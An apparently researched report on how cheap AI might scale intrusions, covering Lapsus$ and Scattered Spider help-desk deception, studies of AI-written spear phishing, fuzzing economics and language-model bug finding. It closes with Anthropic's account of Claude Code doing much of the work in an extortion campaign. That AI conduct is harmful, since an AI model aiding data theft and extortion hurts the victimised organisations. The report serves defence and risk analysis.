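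In September 2022 an intruder whom Uber linked to Lapsus$ got a contractor's password, probably by buying it from other criminals, and kept trying to log in until the contractor approved a login prompt. The intruder then found an administrator's password in a script in a shared folder and used it to get into many of the company's internal tools. The intruder downloaded staff messages and information from an invoicing tool, but Uber found no sign of access to the systems that run its app.

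None of the four companies seems to have published a total cost. Lapsus$ may have earned very little. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone paid the group a ransom, though other experts said some victims had. The group could steal some of the industry's most valuable secrets without knowing how to turn them into money, the same problem Herley described for bank passwords.

### Casinos, shops and a carmaker

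Scattered Spider was better than Lapsus$ at making its victims pay. In September 2023 its members attacked two casino companies, Caesars and MGM Resorts. They deceived an outside IT support firm to get into Caesars and copied the casino company's loyalty-scheme database. Caesars reportedly paid about $15 million. MGM refused to pay. *British hacker gets 6 year sentence for $11.6M crypto theft scheme* (Martin, 2026) reports that the MGM attack paralysed parts of Las Vegas for days and cost the company an estimated $100 million.

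An attack in April 2025 forced the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) to stop selling online for six weeks and left some of its shelves empty, according to Food Manufacture's *M&S profits hit hard* (2025). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that M&S first expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit before insurance and savings. Marks and Spencer's *Preliminary Results for the 52 Weeks Ended 28 March 2026* (2026) show adjusted profit falling from £881.1 million to £671.4 million. The latter figure includes a £100 million insurance payment, without which the fall would have been about £310 million, though other things also affected profits. M&S also spent £131.3 million dealing with the incident, which it counted separately.

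Attackers stole the personal data of 6.5 million members from the Co-op, a food retailer attacked at about the same time. The Co-op took systems offline early, which may have prevented the attackers from encrypting them, but it still estimated that the attack reduced its half-year profit by £80 million.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover is the most expensive case and also the least certain. The company said in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that it had shut down its own systems to limit the attack, but it did not name an attacker. Its British factories stopped for five weeks, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the whole economy at £1.9 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* reports harm to more than 5,000 other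 organisations.

A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility for the Jaguar Land Rover attack, according to CyberMaterial's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack hits UK*, but the carmaker disclosed no technical details. Such groups gain status from famous victims, so the claim alone is weak evidence. It also doesn't show that anyone deceived a help desk.

### Arrests and successors

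Police in London arrested seven people in connection with Lapsus$ in March 2022. Within days the group announced that it was "back from vacation". The FBI last saw it active that September and thinks the arrests probably explain its decline. According to Lanterman (2023), a court found in 2023 that an 18-year-old from Oxford had been a member and had leaked clips of an unreleased video game while on bail.

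British police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 in July 2025 over the attacks on M&S, the Co-op and the department store Harrods, as Krebs (2025), in *UK Arrests Four in ‘Scattered Spider’ Ransom Group*, reported. Several convictions followed in 2026:

- In June, Thalha Jubair, 20, and Owen Flowers, 18, admitted their part in a 2024 attack on Transport for London, according to Krebs (2026), in *Scattered Spider Hackers Plead Guilty on Day 1 of Trial*. Flowers also admitted conspiring to hack two US healthcare companies. Both men received prison sentences in July, as Fadilpašić (2026), in *Teenage TfL hackers sentenced to years in prison following Scattered Spider attacks*, reported.
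- In September, Ahmed Elbadawy, an early member, pleaded guilty in the US. Prosecutors want him to forfeit about $17.6 million in cryptocurrency, along with luxury cars and jewellery, according to Kapko (2026), in *Early Scattered Spider member pleads guilty to cybercrime spree*.
- In November, a US court sentenced Tyler Buchanan, 24, from Dundee, to six years for his part in phishing that stole more than $11.6 million in cryptocurrency. He had used data from company break-ins to find individuals worth robbing.

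More cases are coming. In *Alleged Scattered Spider Member Extradited to US*, Muncaster (2026) describes a teenager whom US authorities took into custody in the summer.

The methods remained in use after the original members were gone. In October 2025, Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, whose name combines those of Scattered Spider, Lapsus$ and the data-theft group ShinyHunters, threatened to publish data from about 40 companies' Salesforce accounts. Criminals had obtained much of the data by phoning employees.

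### Who withstood the attacks

Some organisations fought off these attackers or recovered quickly. The Board does not name them, but says they had several mature layers of defence, noticed suspicious account activity quickly and had practised their response. They also used stronger login checks than codes sent by text or phone call, since the Board considers those codes inadequate for most organisations. Some had set up a separate channel for their security staff, so intruders reading the company's messages couldn't follow the investigation.

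Physical security keys worked best. A key responds only to the genuine website, so an attacker who captures an employee's password on a fake page still can't log in with the password alone. A 2022 phishing campaign provides a rough natural experiment, because the attackers sent similar text messages to employees of both Cloudflare and the communications company Twilio. Twilio was breached. Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the fake page, but the company required security keys and the attackers got no further.

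Security keys don't stop an attacker who can persuade the help desk over the phone to register a new one. After the 2024 attack, Transport for London made around 30,000 employees reset their passwords in person.

The Board's evidence can't give a success rate, because nobody counts the calls that help desks refuse.

### How skilled were they?

In *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023), Robert Joyce, who took part in the review, wrote that the attackers had used "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques" against some of the world's best-defended companies. The Board describes low-skill attacks that cost a few thousand dollars to start. "Low-skill" is a fair description if skill means finding new flaws or writing new tools, because these groups mostly used other people's software.

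The low-skill label fits what they did inside a company less well. The Board found that the attackers had "a remarkable understanding" of their targets' business and its weaknesses. They searched internal documents for passwords and for instructions on reaching the source code, and they impersonated colleagues in the company's chat. One security firm estimated that 40 to 60% of Lapsus$'s break-ins involved exploiting Active Directory, the Windows system that manages a company's accounts. Some of the wider circle used stolen certificates to get malicious code past security software, which takes more than a beginner's skill.

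The FBI and CISA say Scattered Spider members read emails and chats to check whether anyone had noticed them. They often joined security staff's calls about the intrusion, then looked for new ways in. They also created fake employees with social media profiles. Fluent English helped, as did knowing how office workers talk to IT support.

All this counts as depth here because the attackers put effort into one organisation and adapted to what they found. The groups were also tiny, so their record is poor evidence that numbers can replace skill. It does show that the skill needed to enter a large company can be social and organisational, and that a teenager can acquire it without formal training. One researcher told the Board about a Lapsus$ member who, at 11 or 12, was posting about breaking into networks.

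The attackers could also skip companies with good help desks. Lapsus$ held polls on whom to attack next, and Scattered Spider moved from one industry to another.

### Could AI agents do the same?

Much of this work consists of reading, writing and talking, which language models do well. The job titles and workplaces employees post online can be enough to start building a convincing identity, and a model can collect them for thousands of companies. Once inside a company, a model could read its messages much faster than a person, as Carlini and colleagues demonstrated on a small scale with the Enron emails. AI-written phishing has also worked well in experiments.

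Synthetic voices and faces have already fooled employees. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of senior colleagues. However, humans planned that fraud, and the victim had no reason to expect an impostor, whereas a good help desk does.

There seems to be no public case of an AI agent learning a company's procedures over several calls, talking its way in and then outwitting the security team, all without human help. The capabilities for each step exist separately, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that an agent couldn't do it.

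If an AI agent could do this, the number of intrusions might rise sharply. According to Krebs, US prosecutors allege that Jubair and other members carried out 120 intrusions involving 47 US organisations between May 2022 and September 2025, or about three a month, and that victims paid at least $115 million. If AI agents approached 5,000 large companies and succeeded at 2% of them, a rate invented for illustration, they would have 100 footholds, perhaps within days. Following up on all of them would take 100 capable agents, but attackers would no longer need to recruit more young people who are persuasive and willing to risk prison.

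Making many attempts helps much less against one chosen company. A help desk that receives 50 suspicious password reset requests in a week will probably notice. It can then adopt a rule for every later caller, such as calling employees back on a number already on file. Since criminals can also take over phone numbers, the company might have to insist on meeting the employee in person. Copies of an AI can't easily pass an in-person check without a human accomplice, though they could look for one, as Lapsus$ did.

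### What they did not reach

These groups gained access to their victims' source code and customer records, and took control of many internal systems. Lapsus$ also attacked Brazil's health ministry and claimed to have taken and deleted 50 terabytes of data. The attack disrupted the country's vaccination records.

There is no public evidence that either group entered a classified network or took control of weapons or a power grid. London's trains and buses kept running after the attack on Transport for London. Jaguar Land Rover's factories stopped after the company shut down its own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss* notes that the loss estimate could rise if the attack seriously affected industrial equipment.

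Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider mostly don't seem to have tried to take control of systems like power grids. They wanted money, fame or amusement, and attacking a grid would have brought far more police attention without an obvious way to get paid. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how well such systems would withstand an equally persistent attacker who did want to control them.

In one case, Lapsus$ gained access to a US phone company's internal tools and tried, but failed, to take over accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department staff. The Board attributes the failure to extra protections on those accounts. The same tools could move ordinary customers' numbers.

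## Measuring AI spear phishing against well-defended organisations

Scattered Spider's members often made several phone calls to deceive one company. Deceiving staff by email takes less effort, and researchers have measured it much better. Phishing means sending a message while posing as someone trustworthy, usually to get the reader to open a link, enter a password or run a program. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person, for instance by mentioning a project they are working on.

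Tailoring a phishing email to every employee used to take too long. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves writing tailored emails to four targets and took about 34 minutes for each, mostly on research. At that rate, one person would need about a year and a half to write to 5,000 employees. Their AI tool did the same work for roughly four cents an email, which would come to $200 for all 5,000.

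### What the AI experiments measured

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and divided them into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails by human experts and emails researched and written entirely by AI each got 54%, and AI emails that a person could correct got 56%. In an earlier experiment with 112 people, GPT-4's emails got only 37%, while emails written to an expert's rules got 74%, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*.

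The 54% is a poor guide to what would happen in a company. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate could be from 35% to 71%. The recruits had signed up to receive marketing emails matched to their field, so clicking on a relevant offer was hardly a mistake. The experts also sent the same email to their whole group, so the study didn't compare AI with a person who tailored each message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results in a journal, so its later date doesn't mean that newer models were tested.

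Click rates were much lower in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), in which 108 older volunteers in California received 268 AI-written emails. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked, a rate of only 4.5% per email. The paper calls them "compromised", but they only opened a link to a page explaining the study.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the best field study. It covered 7,741 employees of a German university during the university's regular phishing training. For people with public information online, small open-weight models searched that information, wrote a profile and composed an email, for about $0.03 per person. About 10% of recipients clicked, compared with about 4% for two generic emails, one written by a person and one by AI. Emails from a security researcher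 who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people had a 24% click rate.

Tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of perhaps 1.5 to 2, less than the near tripling that Czybik and colleagues conclude. Their comparison is not quite fair because most of the people who received generic emails had no public information online, and such people clicked less than others. Among recipients who did have public information, about 7% clicked in the generic AI email and about 5% in the generic human-written one, though only about 300 such people received each.

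More information about a target didn't always make the emails more effective. The third of employees with the longest profiles clicked on only 6% of the tailored emails, about half the rate of the others. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles into vaguer messages, and a survey suggests why that matters. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 US workers emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of workplace detail. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that workers would say they'd click, but vague or wrong details made them suspicious. The workers knew the emails were fake, so the survey measures what people find convincing rather than what they do.

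Newer models probably do better than those Czybik and colleagues used, the largest of which had 14 billion parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. SecurityWeek reports that in tests by Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, AI emails were 31% less effective than human experts' emails in 2023 and 24% more effective in March 2025.

None of these experiments measured a real break-in, and none tested an organisation with the defences of a bank or an AI developer. There are ethical reasons for this gap. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, had volunteers rate how suspicious AI emails looked, explaining that testing the emails on the real targets would raise serious ethical concerns.

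### How often staff click anyway

Large companies have tested their own staff with ordinary phishing for years. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of one company over 15 months. The employees clicked on 5.7% of the emails, and for 4.1% of the emails they went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password. The researchers did not check whether the passwords were real.

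In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues did a similar study of 19,789 employees at a Californian hospital system. Only 1.8% clicked on an email about an Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about a change in holiday policy. The choice of story made this difference without any personal tailoring, so an AI that learned which stories work might gain more than one that researched every employee. Training reduced the average click rate by only 1.7 percentage points.

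The typical rate across many companies is lower. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's median for email tests is 1.4%.

### One organisation with 5,000 staff

Suppose an attacker sends one message to each of 5,000 employees, and 1% of delivered messages lead the reader to enter a working password on a fake page. The attacker can expect 50 passwords. If the employees decide independently, the chance of getting none is practically zero.

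The table adds defences one after another. Their strengths are invented, and each row includes the defences above it.

| Defence added | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | Almost 100% |
| Mail filter stops 90% of messages | 5 | 99% |
| Early reports save half of the remaining victims | 2.5 | 92% |
| Phishing-resistant login covers 98% of accounts | 0.05 | 5% |
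| Device checks stop 90% of the remaining logins | 0.005 | 0.5% |

#### Mail filters

The table assumes that the filter catches or misses each message independently. If all 5,000 messages were identical, the filter might catch all of them or none. If it had a 90% chance of catching them all, the attacker would still get five passwords on average, but the chance of getting any would fall from 99% to 10%. Unique AI-written messages therefore help an attacker who needs only one success, because they make failures less correlated.

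Real filters vary this much. In two months of the hospital study, staff misconfigured one group's exemption, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails. The German university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested it. The hospital sent the same few messages to thousands of people, which probably made them easier to catch. But even unique emails often share a sender or a web address, and Czybik and colleagues say the sender names would have given theirs away.

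Language models may make better filters. In Heiding and colleagues' 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 emails are far too few to show how often it would block real business email.

#### Reports from the first recipients

One employee who reports a phishing email can protect the others. Staff in Lain and colleagues' study reported 9.4% of the fake emails, and about a tenth of the reports came within five minutes. At the same rates, 5,000 simultaneous messages would produce about 47 reports in the first five minutes. The security team could then delete the remaining copies, block the fake page and reset the passwords of anyone who had visited it. These steps stop the rest of the campaign at once, but they can come too late for the people who answered first.

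Even if an attacker sent the messages slowly, the first reaction would be a report about 70% of the time, because employees in that study reported emails more than twice as often as they fell for them. Whether one report is enough to stop the attack depends on whether the security team recognises the email as part of one.

#### Login keys and device checks

Phishing-resistant login works even if nobody notices that a page is fake. When an employee registers a security key, or a passkey stored on a phone or laptop, the device creates a secret tied to the website's address. At each login, the website sends a random number, and the browser passes it to the device along with the page's address. The device uses the secret to sign the number only if that address is the registered one. A fake page has a different address, so it gets no usable signature. A code sent by text doesn't give this protection,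 because a fake page can collect the code and pass it to the real site within seconds.

If every account requires a security key, the attacker could send 500,000 messages, collect 5,000 passwords and still be unable to log in with any of them. Security keys protected Cloudflare in this way in 2022. Device checks have a similar effect. If an organisation accepts logins only from computers it has registered, a stolen password won't work on the attacker's own machine.

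Both defences protect only the accounts they cover. In the table, 100 of the 5,000 accounts have no key, perhaps because they belong to contractors or run old software. If the same accounts are exempt from device checks, adding those checks, as in the last row, leaves the risk at 5%. An attacker can also get past both defences by deceiving the help desk.

More attempts matter again wherever such gaps exist. If the final risk is 0.5% for each campaign, weekly campaigns for a year would have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the company learned nothing from the earlier ones. An attacker who ran one campaign against each of 1,000 similar companies would get into about five of them. Better messages also help the attacker. Raising the success rate from 1% to 10% would increase the final risk for one company from 0.5% to about 5%.

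### Whether someone always clicks

Security staff often say that someone always clicks. This is true in a large organisation, so a defence that relies on nobody making a mistake will eventually fail. Over eight months, 56% of the hospital employees clicked at least once. In Lain and colleagues' study, 32% did, and a quarter of all employees did something dangerous.

But opening a link on an up-to-date computer usually gives the attacker nothing unless the reader also enters a password or runs a program, and a password may not be enough to log in. An attacker who gets into an ordinary employee's account still has to get from there to the system that matters. Czybik and colleagues recommend dividing up the network and giving each account as few rights as possible, so that one mistake gives an attacker little access.

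Many organisations lack these protections. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes the first access in 16% of breaches to phishing, and finds that only 23% of the outside suppliers it examined had fully fixed missing or weak second login checks on their cloud accounts. Tailored AI email therefore seriously threatens ordinary companies and works well for collecting footholds for a pooled goal, but sending more emails adds very little against a single target with complete coverage.

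### Phone calls, video and stolen sessions

Attackers can avoid some of these defences by using something other than email. Phone calls bypass mail filters and give the person answering little time to think. Verizon found a median success rate of 2% in tests that companies ran by phone and text message, compared with 1.4% for email. The difference is modest and based on few campaigns, and Verizon had trouble finding companies that ran such tests.

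Deceiving one employee can be enough to give attackers control of customer accounts. In August 2023, attackers posing as IT staff texted several employees of Retool, a software company, and one employee logged in on a fake login page. The attackers then phoned that employee, using what Retool described as a deepfake of a colleague's voice, and obtained another login code. They used the code to add their own device to the employee's account, reached internal administration tools and took over the accounts of 27 customers. If the employee had used a security key instead of login codes, there would have been no code to read out.

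An imitated voice also failed in 2024, when a caller who sounded like Ferrari's chief executive gave up after a manager asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended. The fake video call at Arup succeeded, but it was a payment fraud and needed no access to the company's network. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) reports a 56% rise in AI-driven attacks, led by deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware. This suggests that such attempts are becoming common, but the figure does not show how many lead to a foothold.

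Session theft is a more direct way around strong logins. After a login, a website gives the browser a token so that the user doesn't have to log in again on every page, and anyone who copies the token can often continue the session. Attackers can steal the token with a fake page that relays the login to the real site. Microsoft reported in 2022 that one campaign had tried this against more than 10,000 organisations in less than a year, so attackers can use it at scale. Security keys defeat this method because the browser reports the fake page's address.

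Security keys don't help if malware steals the session token from the employee's own computer after login. This happened in December 2022 to CircleCI, a company that builds and tests other companies' software. Malware on an engineer's laptop stole the token for a session that had already passed the second login check. The intruders used it to impersonate the engineer, who could create access tokens for the company's main systems, and they copied customers' passwords and keys. Repeating the device check during the session, or tying the token to one machine, makes a stolen token much less useful. The attacker then has to work through the infected laptop, where the company's security software may detect the intrusion.

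## Testing whether computing can replace expert insight in finding bugs

Even an organisation that requires a security key for every account can lose control of a server if the server's software has an unfixed flaw. Finding new flaws takes skill, but programmers automated part of the work long before language models existed. Unlike phishing and password guessing, this search can run on a private copy of the program, so failed attempts use computing time but set off no alarms. If enough computing reliably turned up new flaws, even a mediocre attacker could get into some well-defended systems.

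### How fuzzing works

Manès, Han and colleagues (2018), in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, describe fuzzing as repeatedly running a program on generated inputs that may be malformed. A typical fuzzer repeats four steps:

1. It takes a sample input, such as a small image file, and changes it at random.
2. It runs the program on the result, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.
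3. It watches for crashes. Extra checks built into the program also stop it when it misuses memory without crashing.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for more changes.

The last step lets random changes gradually reach code deeper in the program. First, someone usually has to write a harness, a short program that passes the inputs to the part of the software being tested.

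Google's OSS-Fuzz service has fuzzed open-source software continuously since December 2016. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) report in *OSS-Fuzz* that in its first five months the service was running 10 trillion inputs a day and found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them possible security flaws. High-volume testing can find flaws that earlier searches missed. In *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, Gaynor describes adding two image-processing programs to OSS-Fuzz that others had already fuzzed and audited. The service found security flaws in each within hours, and eventually more than 425 in the two together.

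Yet some flaws survive years of fuzzing, and GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains why. OSS-Fuzz had covered GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux computers, for seven years, but its harnesses reached only about 19% of the code. A GitHub researcher then found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Other flaws appear only with one exact value, with an input of over two gigabytes, or after far longer than the few milliseconds a fuzzer allows for each run; one took 12 hours to trigger. Fuzzers also struggle with logic flaws, such as a login page that lets people in without a password, because these don't crash the program.

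Better harnesses help with some of this, and language models can write them. SC Media reports that harnesses written by a Google model reached 370,000 more lines of code and found 26 bugs.

### The rising price of each new bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured how much more fuzzers find when given more computing. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. Most runs lasted six hours, and they repeated each one at least four times. Each program in one set of 25 had a known vulnerability, so they could count how many of these the fuzzer found. For the other programs, they counted crashes or measured how much code the fuzzer reached.

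The researchers estimated how thousands of machines would perform instead of renting them. They assumed that twice as many machines would work twice as fast, and divided their recorded times accordingly. A crash after six hours on one machine therefore counts as a crash after 42 seconds on 512 machines. The estimate leaves out the effort of coordinating the machines, so real costs would be higher.

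On this basis, 512 machines need under a minute to cause the same 166 crashes that take one machine almost six hours. That result follows directly from the assumption. The other result is an empirical finding about software that in a fixed time, each doubling of the machines added only about as many new flaws as the one before, so each further flaw required exponentially more machines.

The explanation is that some flaws are much rarer than others. If each random input has a chance pᵢ of triggering flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is:

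S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n]

Suppose one machine runs 100 million inputs a day on a program with eight flaws. One input in a million triggers the easiest flaw, and each flaw after that takes, on average, ten times as many inputs to trigger as the one before.

| Machines | Flaws found in a day | Average time to find the third flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 24 hours |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.4 hours |
| 100 | 4.7 | 14 minutes |
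| 1,000 | 5.7 | 1.4 minutes |

A thousand machines find the third flaw a thousand times faster, but in a day they find only three more flaws than one machine does. Schaeffer and colleagues saw similar diminishing returns when language models retried maths problems.

The exponential growth in the number of machines needed applies to a random search through flaws that vary widely in difficulty. The chance of finding one particular flaw, while small, rises almost in proportion to the number of machines, as with repeated break-in attempts. A better search method can also reduce the number of machines needed. In the example, a fuzzer that made every flaw ten times as likely to turn up would help as much as having ten times as many machines.

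### Searching by reading the code

A language model may be such a method, since it can read code, work out where a mistake is likely and write an input to test for it. In an early example from 2024, researchers gave Google's agent Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite, a database program built into most phones, and asked it to look for flaws like ones that programmers had already fixed. It found a memory flaw, which SQLite's developers corrected before the official release. The researchers then fuzzed SQLite for 150 processor-hours without finding the flaw, though OSS-Fuzz normally does far more fuzzing than that.

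The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was a much larger test. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credits. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

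Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later checked how many of these flaws needed AI. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs three times, for up to six hours each, using only the harnesses that could reach a planted flaw. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws. The teams' systems found 22 of the 29 that it missed, and Zhang and colleagues give most of the credit to language models. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs needed inputs in complicated formats, which a model can learn by reading the code.

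This is good evidence that language models find flaws that random search would miss or take a long time to find. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that told the system which code had just changed, which greatly narrows the search, and experts had spent up to two years building the systems. Much of the winning team's lead came from its software still running after its rivals' systems had stopped. Zhang and colleagues think a system that applied basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

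The systems also found 25 flaws that nobody had planted, according to Zhang and colleagues. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in real software during a follow-up programme.

### What Mythos Preview found, and for how much

Anthropic used a simpler set-up for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies at once and told each to focus on a different file so that they would not keep finding the same bug. Another copy then checked the reports.

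The table compares the money spent in these searches with what they found. The challenge figures come from DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

| Search | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final, seven systems | $359,000, including $82,000 for language models | 54 planted flaws, plus patches and some real flaws |
| Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely |
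| Mythos Preview on FFmpeg, a video program, several hundred runs | About $10,000 | Several important vulnerabilities |

The challenge teams spent about $6,600 per distinct planted flaw, but that money also paid for patches and for several systems finding the same flaw. The OpenBSD run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, though nobody could have predicted which of the thousand runs would succeed.

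None of these figures shows how the cost of finding each new bug changes as the search continues. There seems to be no published experiment that doubles a model's budget on the same software and counts the extra bugs, as Böhme and Falk did for fuzzers. Language models have clearly made some hard bugs cheaper to find, but the cost of finding more may still rise exponentially from that lower starting point.

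Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic compared models at an equal number of attempts, running each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels and one more serious crash, but never took full control of a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two mildest levels and took full control of ten programs. In a separate test on flaws in the Firefox browser, without some of its usual defences, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

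If attempts were independent, someone using Opus 4.6 would have needed about 90 times as many attempts to match the Firefox result. Where the weaker model never succeeded, we cannot tell how many attempts it would need, or whether any number would be enough.

Even after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview could not turn any of the flaws it found into a working remote attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did combine two, three or four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

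#### An outside review

Anthropic reported all these results about its own product, and it could publish details of very few flaws because over 99% had no patch yet. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, so the jump is probably real but its size is uncertain. Mythos 5, released the same month, was only modestly better.

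The improvement in finding flaws is harder to judge. In May, 21 large organisations published serious vulnerabilities at a rate 262% above their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them.

The results for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this explanation. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Curl is only one program, but its results suggest that a better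 model helps much less where other tools have already removed the easier bugs.

### Many bugs, experts' bugs and the bug that matters

Computing can find many bugs. Böhme and Falk report that Google's fuzzers had found about 27,000 in Chrome and other open-source projects by 2020. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* gives evidence that a breadth-first method, which spreads effort widely, makes human bug-hunting teams more effective too. That method suits an attacker who can use a flaw in almost any program.

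Whether computing finds the bugs that experts find depends on the kind of search. Fuzzing alone missed the 29 flaws in GStreamer, but Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed for 16 years. The FFmpeg flaw appears only when one video frame has 65,536 slices, whereas ordinary video has a handful. The best models can therefore do much of an expert's work in finding bugs, but they do it by supplying insight cheaply. The comparison with Opus 4.6 gives no reason to think many runs of a weaker model would do as well.

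One piece of contrary evidence is a claim by the security start-up AISLE, cited by Epoch AI, that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic publicised. But recognising a flaw in a piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program, and the attacker still needs an exploit.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that computing will find a bug in the particular system an attacker needs to break into. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs out of roughly 1,000 projects. An attacker who needed a particular project would have had about a 1% chance, although one who could use any of them would have had ten to choose from. More runs would raise that chance by an unknown amount. The target would also have to use the program, the attacker would have to be able to reach it, and the exploit would have to work despite the target's other defences.

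But an attacker who wants to break into one organisation can use a flaw in any product it exposes. If it exposes ten products and each has a 1% chance of yielding a usable flaw, the chance of finding at least one is about 10%. Many hardened targets also run common operating systems and browsers, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and every major browser. In the operating system FreeBSD, it exploited a 17-year-old flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server running a common file-sharing service.

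A strong model with a large budget could therefore gain initial access to some hardened targets. Moving from there to the system the attacker wants to reach is a separate ability, which AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* tests with simulated multi-step attacks.

### The same search before release

Defenders can run the same search before releasing a program, and fixing a flaw then removes it for every user. Böhme and Falk give an example in which Google is running 25,000 machines and no longer finding bugs. It uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would then have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month.

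That estimate seems too low by their own law. A hundredfold increase in machines is between six and seven doublings, so five bugs is about 0.75 per doubling. The attacker, with twice Google's machines, would have a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one. But if the remaining flaws follow the same pattern, an attacker with only 25,000 machines would have about a 1% chance. Searching first with far more computing is a strong defence against fuzzing by someone with less, though an attacker with a better method could still find what the defender missed.

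Finding flaws helps defenders only if they also fix them correctly. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, running an older model, patch the challenge programs. Human reviewers found that 20 of the 53 patches that passed all the automatic checks were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

A correct patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Many owners take weeks to install a patch, so an attacker with such a model would often have time to exploit the known flaw without having to find a new one.

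## The 2025 reports of AI-run espionage and extortion

Anthropic's reports from August and November 2025 describe two operations against real organisations in which its model Claude did much of the work. A lone extortionist ran the first, and a state espionage group ran the second. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do and what Claude produced, but not what the attackers did without Claude.

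### One extortionist and 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a data theft operation. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen data unless the victims paid, and mostly demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

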